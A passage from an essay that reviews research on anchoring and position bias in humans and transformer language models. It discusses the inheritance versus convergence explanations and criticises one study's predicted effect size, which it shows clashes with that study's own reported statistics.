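Wu, Guo and Yiu tested their theory on people in two experiments, with 464 participants in the final analysis. In the first, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. Some saw the anchor before a passage of background information, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower ratio means stronger anchoring. The ratio averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

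They had predicted the size of this difference, in standard deviations, with the formula

d = κ × (1 − e^(−βL))

They took β = 0.0127 from their tests on language models and L = 4 from the usual estimate of how many items people can hold in working memory. These values make the bracket about 0.05. The predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55 then requires the constant κ to be between about 7 and 11, and they set κ using earlier research on human anchoring. The predicted size is therefore due much more to the choice of κ than to their tests on language models.

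The reported difference is 0.52, which is within the predicted range. But the reported averages and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) imply a difference of about 0.79, and the test statistic implies about 0.76. Both are well outside the range.

The direction of the effect is easier to accept, but it has other explanations. People who read the background first may already have an estimate in mind when they see the anchor. Seeing the anchor first could also affect which facts people notice in the passage, consistent with selective accessibility.

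In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number with two or six digits. The order of anchor and background affected estimates more when the number had six digits. The effect was also larger in people with less working memory, at 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. This suggests that limited memory contributes to the effect in people. Wu, Guo and Yiu acknowledge that language models have no limit comparable to the human one of about four items, so people and models may not share this cause.

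### Position bias

More careful work on position bias finds that it results from several competing effects. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied simplified networks with only attention layers. It proved that without any signal for distance, the influence of the first token grows with each layer until it dominates, because early tokens affect later ones both directly and through all the tokens in between.

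Many models also have a mechanism that makes each token attend more to its neighbours. For one such mechanism, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the most influential token lies roughly

x = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the preference for nearby tokens. With m = 0.5, that is about 3 tokens back after two layers and 15 after ten. Reading from left to right therefore doesn't always favour the beginning.

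The training data mattered too. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured earlier positions. When it was always first or last, some networks did better at both ends than in the middle, which didn't happen with the evenly distributed data.

Real models often show this U-shaped pattern, known as "lost in the middle". *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains part of it by adding residual connections to the attention-only theory. These connections carry each token's hidden state forward from layer to layer, which strengthens the influence of recent tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the new theory's average error in predicting each position's influence was 0.09 on a scale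 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

Some of this pattern exists before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly each token affects the final hidden state in versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2 with random weights. The first and last tokens already had the most influence, which the models can't have inherited from human text. However, Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both point out that influence on a hidden state isn't the same as accuracy on a task, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the pattern.

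*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) provides the best evidence for convergence. It trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, which contain no human judgements to copy. Some models had to recall the whole list in any order. Although the correct answers in training came in shuffled order, these models tended to start at the beginning and work forwards, as people do. Models that had to recall only the last few words favoured the end of the list. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the two ends better than the middle.

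Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network to recall whole lists, to test whether reading order mattered. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, started recalling from the beginning of the list. T5, which takes in the whole list at once, was about equally likely to start anywhere. Primacy therefore seems to need both a task that uses the whole list and a network that reads in order, as convergence predicts.

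A similar experiment could test where anchoring comes from. Researchers could train small models from scratch on artificial text in which an earlier, irrelevant number never helps to predict a later estimate. The results would favour convergence if the models still anchored, and inheritance if they anchored only after the researchers added human-like estimates to the text.

### What each origin would mean for the analogy

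If models inherit a bias such as anchoring, their answers can match people's even if the underlying process differs. GPT-4o's loss aversion varied with the estimate in the paper it had just read, and this could happen without anything that works like a person's dislike of losing money. Inheritance therefore supports the analogy in behaviour but leaves open whether it extends to internal representations.

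Even if a model develops a bias for itself through convergence, the shared constraint makes it like people only in the problem it has to solve. Wu, Guo and Yiu accept this, writing that bias comes "from the structure of the problem, not the structure of the solver".

People and language models can both show primacy, better recall of the first items in a list, for different reasons. Salvatore and colleagues found that primacy in their models depended on attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When they disrupted the layers responsible, primacy disappeared, and the GPT-2 models got worse at recalling whole lists but not at recalling the last few words. Wu, Guo and Yiu attribute primacy in people to rehearsing the early items and storing them in long-term memory.

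Convergence would support the representational analogy only if the constraint allowed just one workable process. That seems unlikely for anchoring, since Llama and Qwen both process text from left to right but carry much of the effect in different layers.
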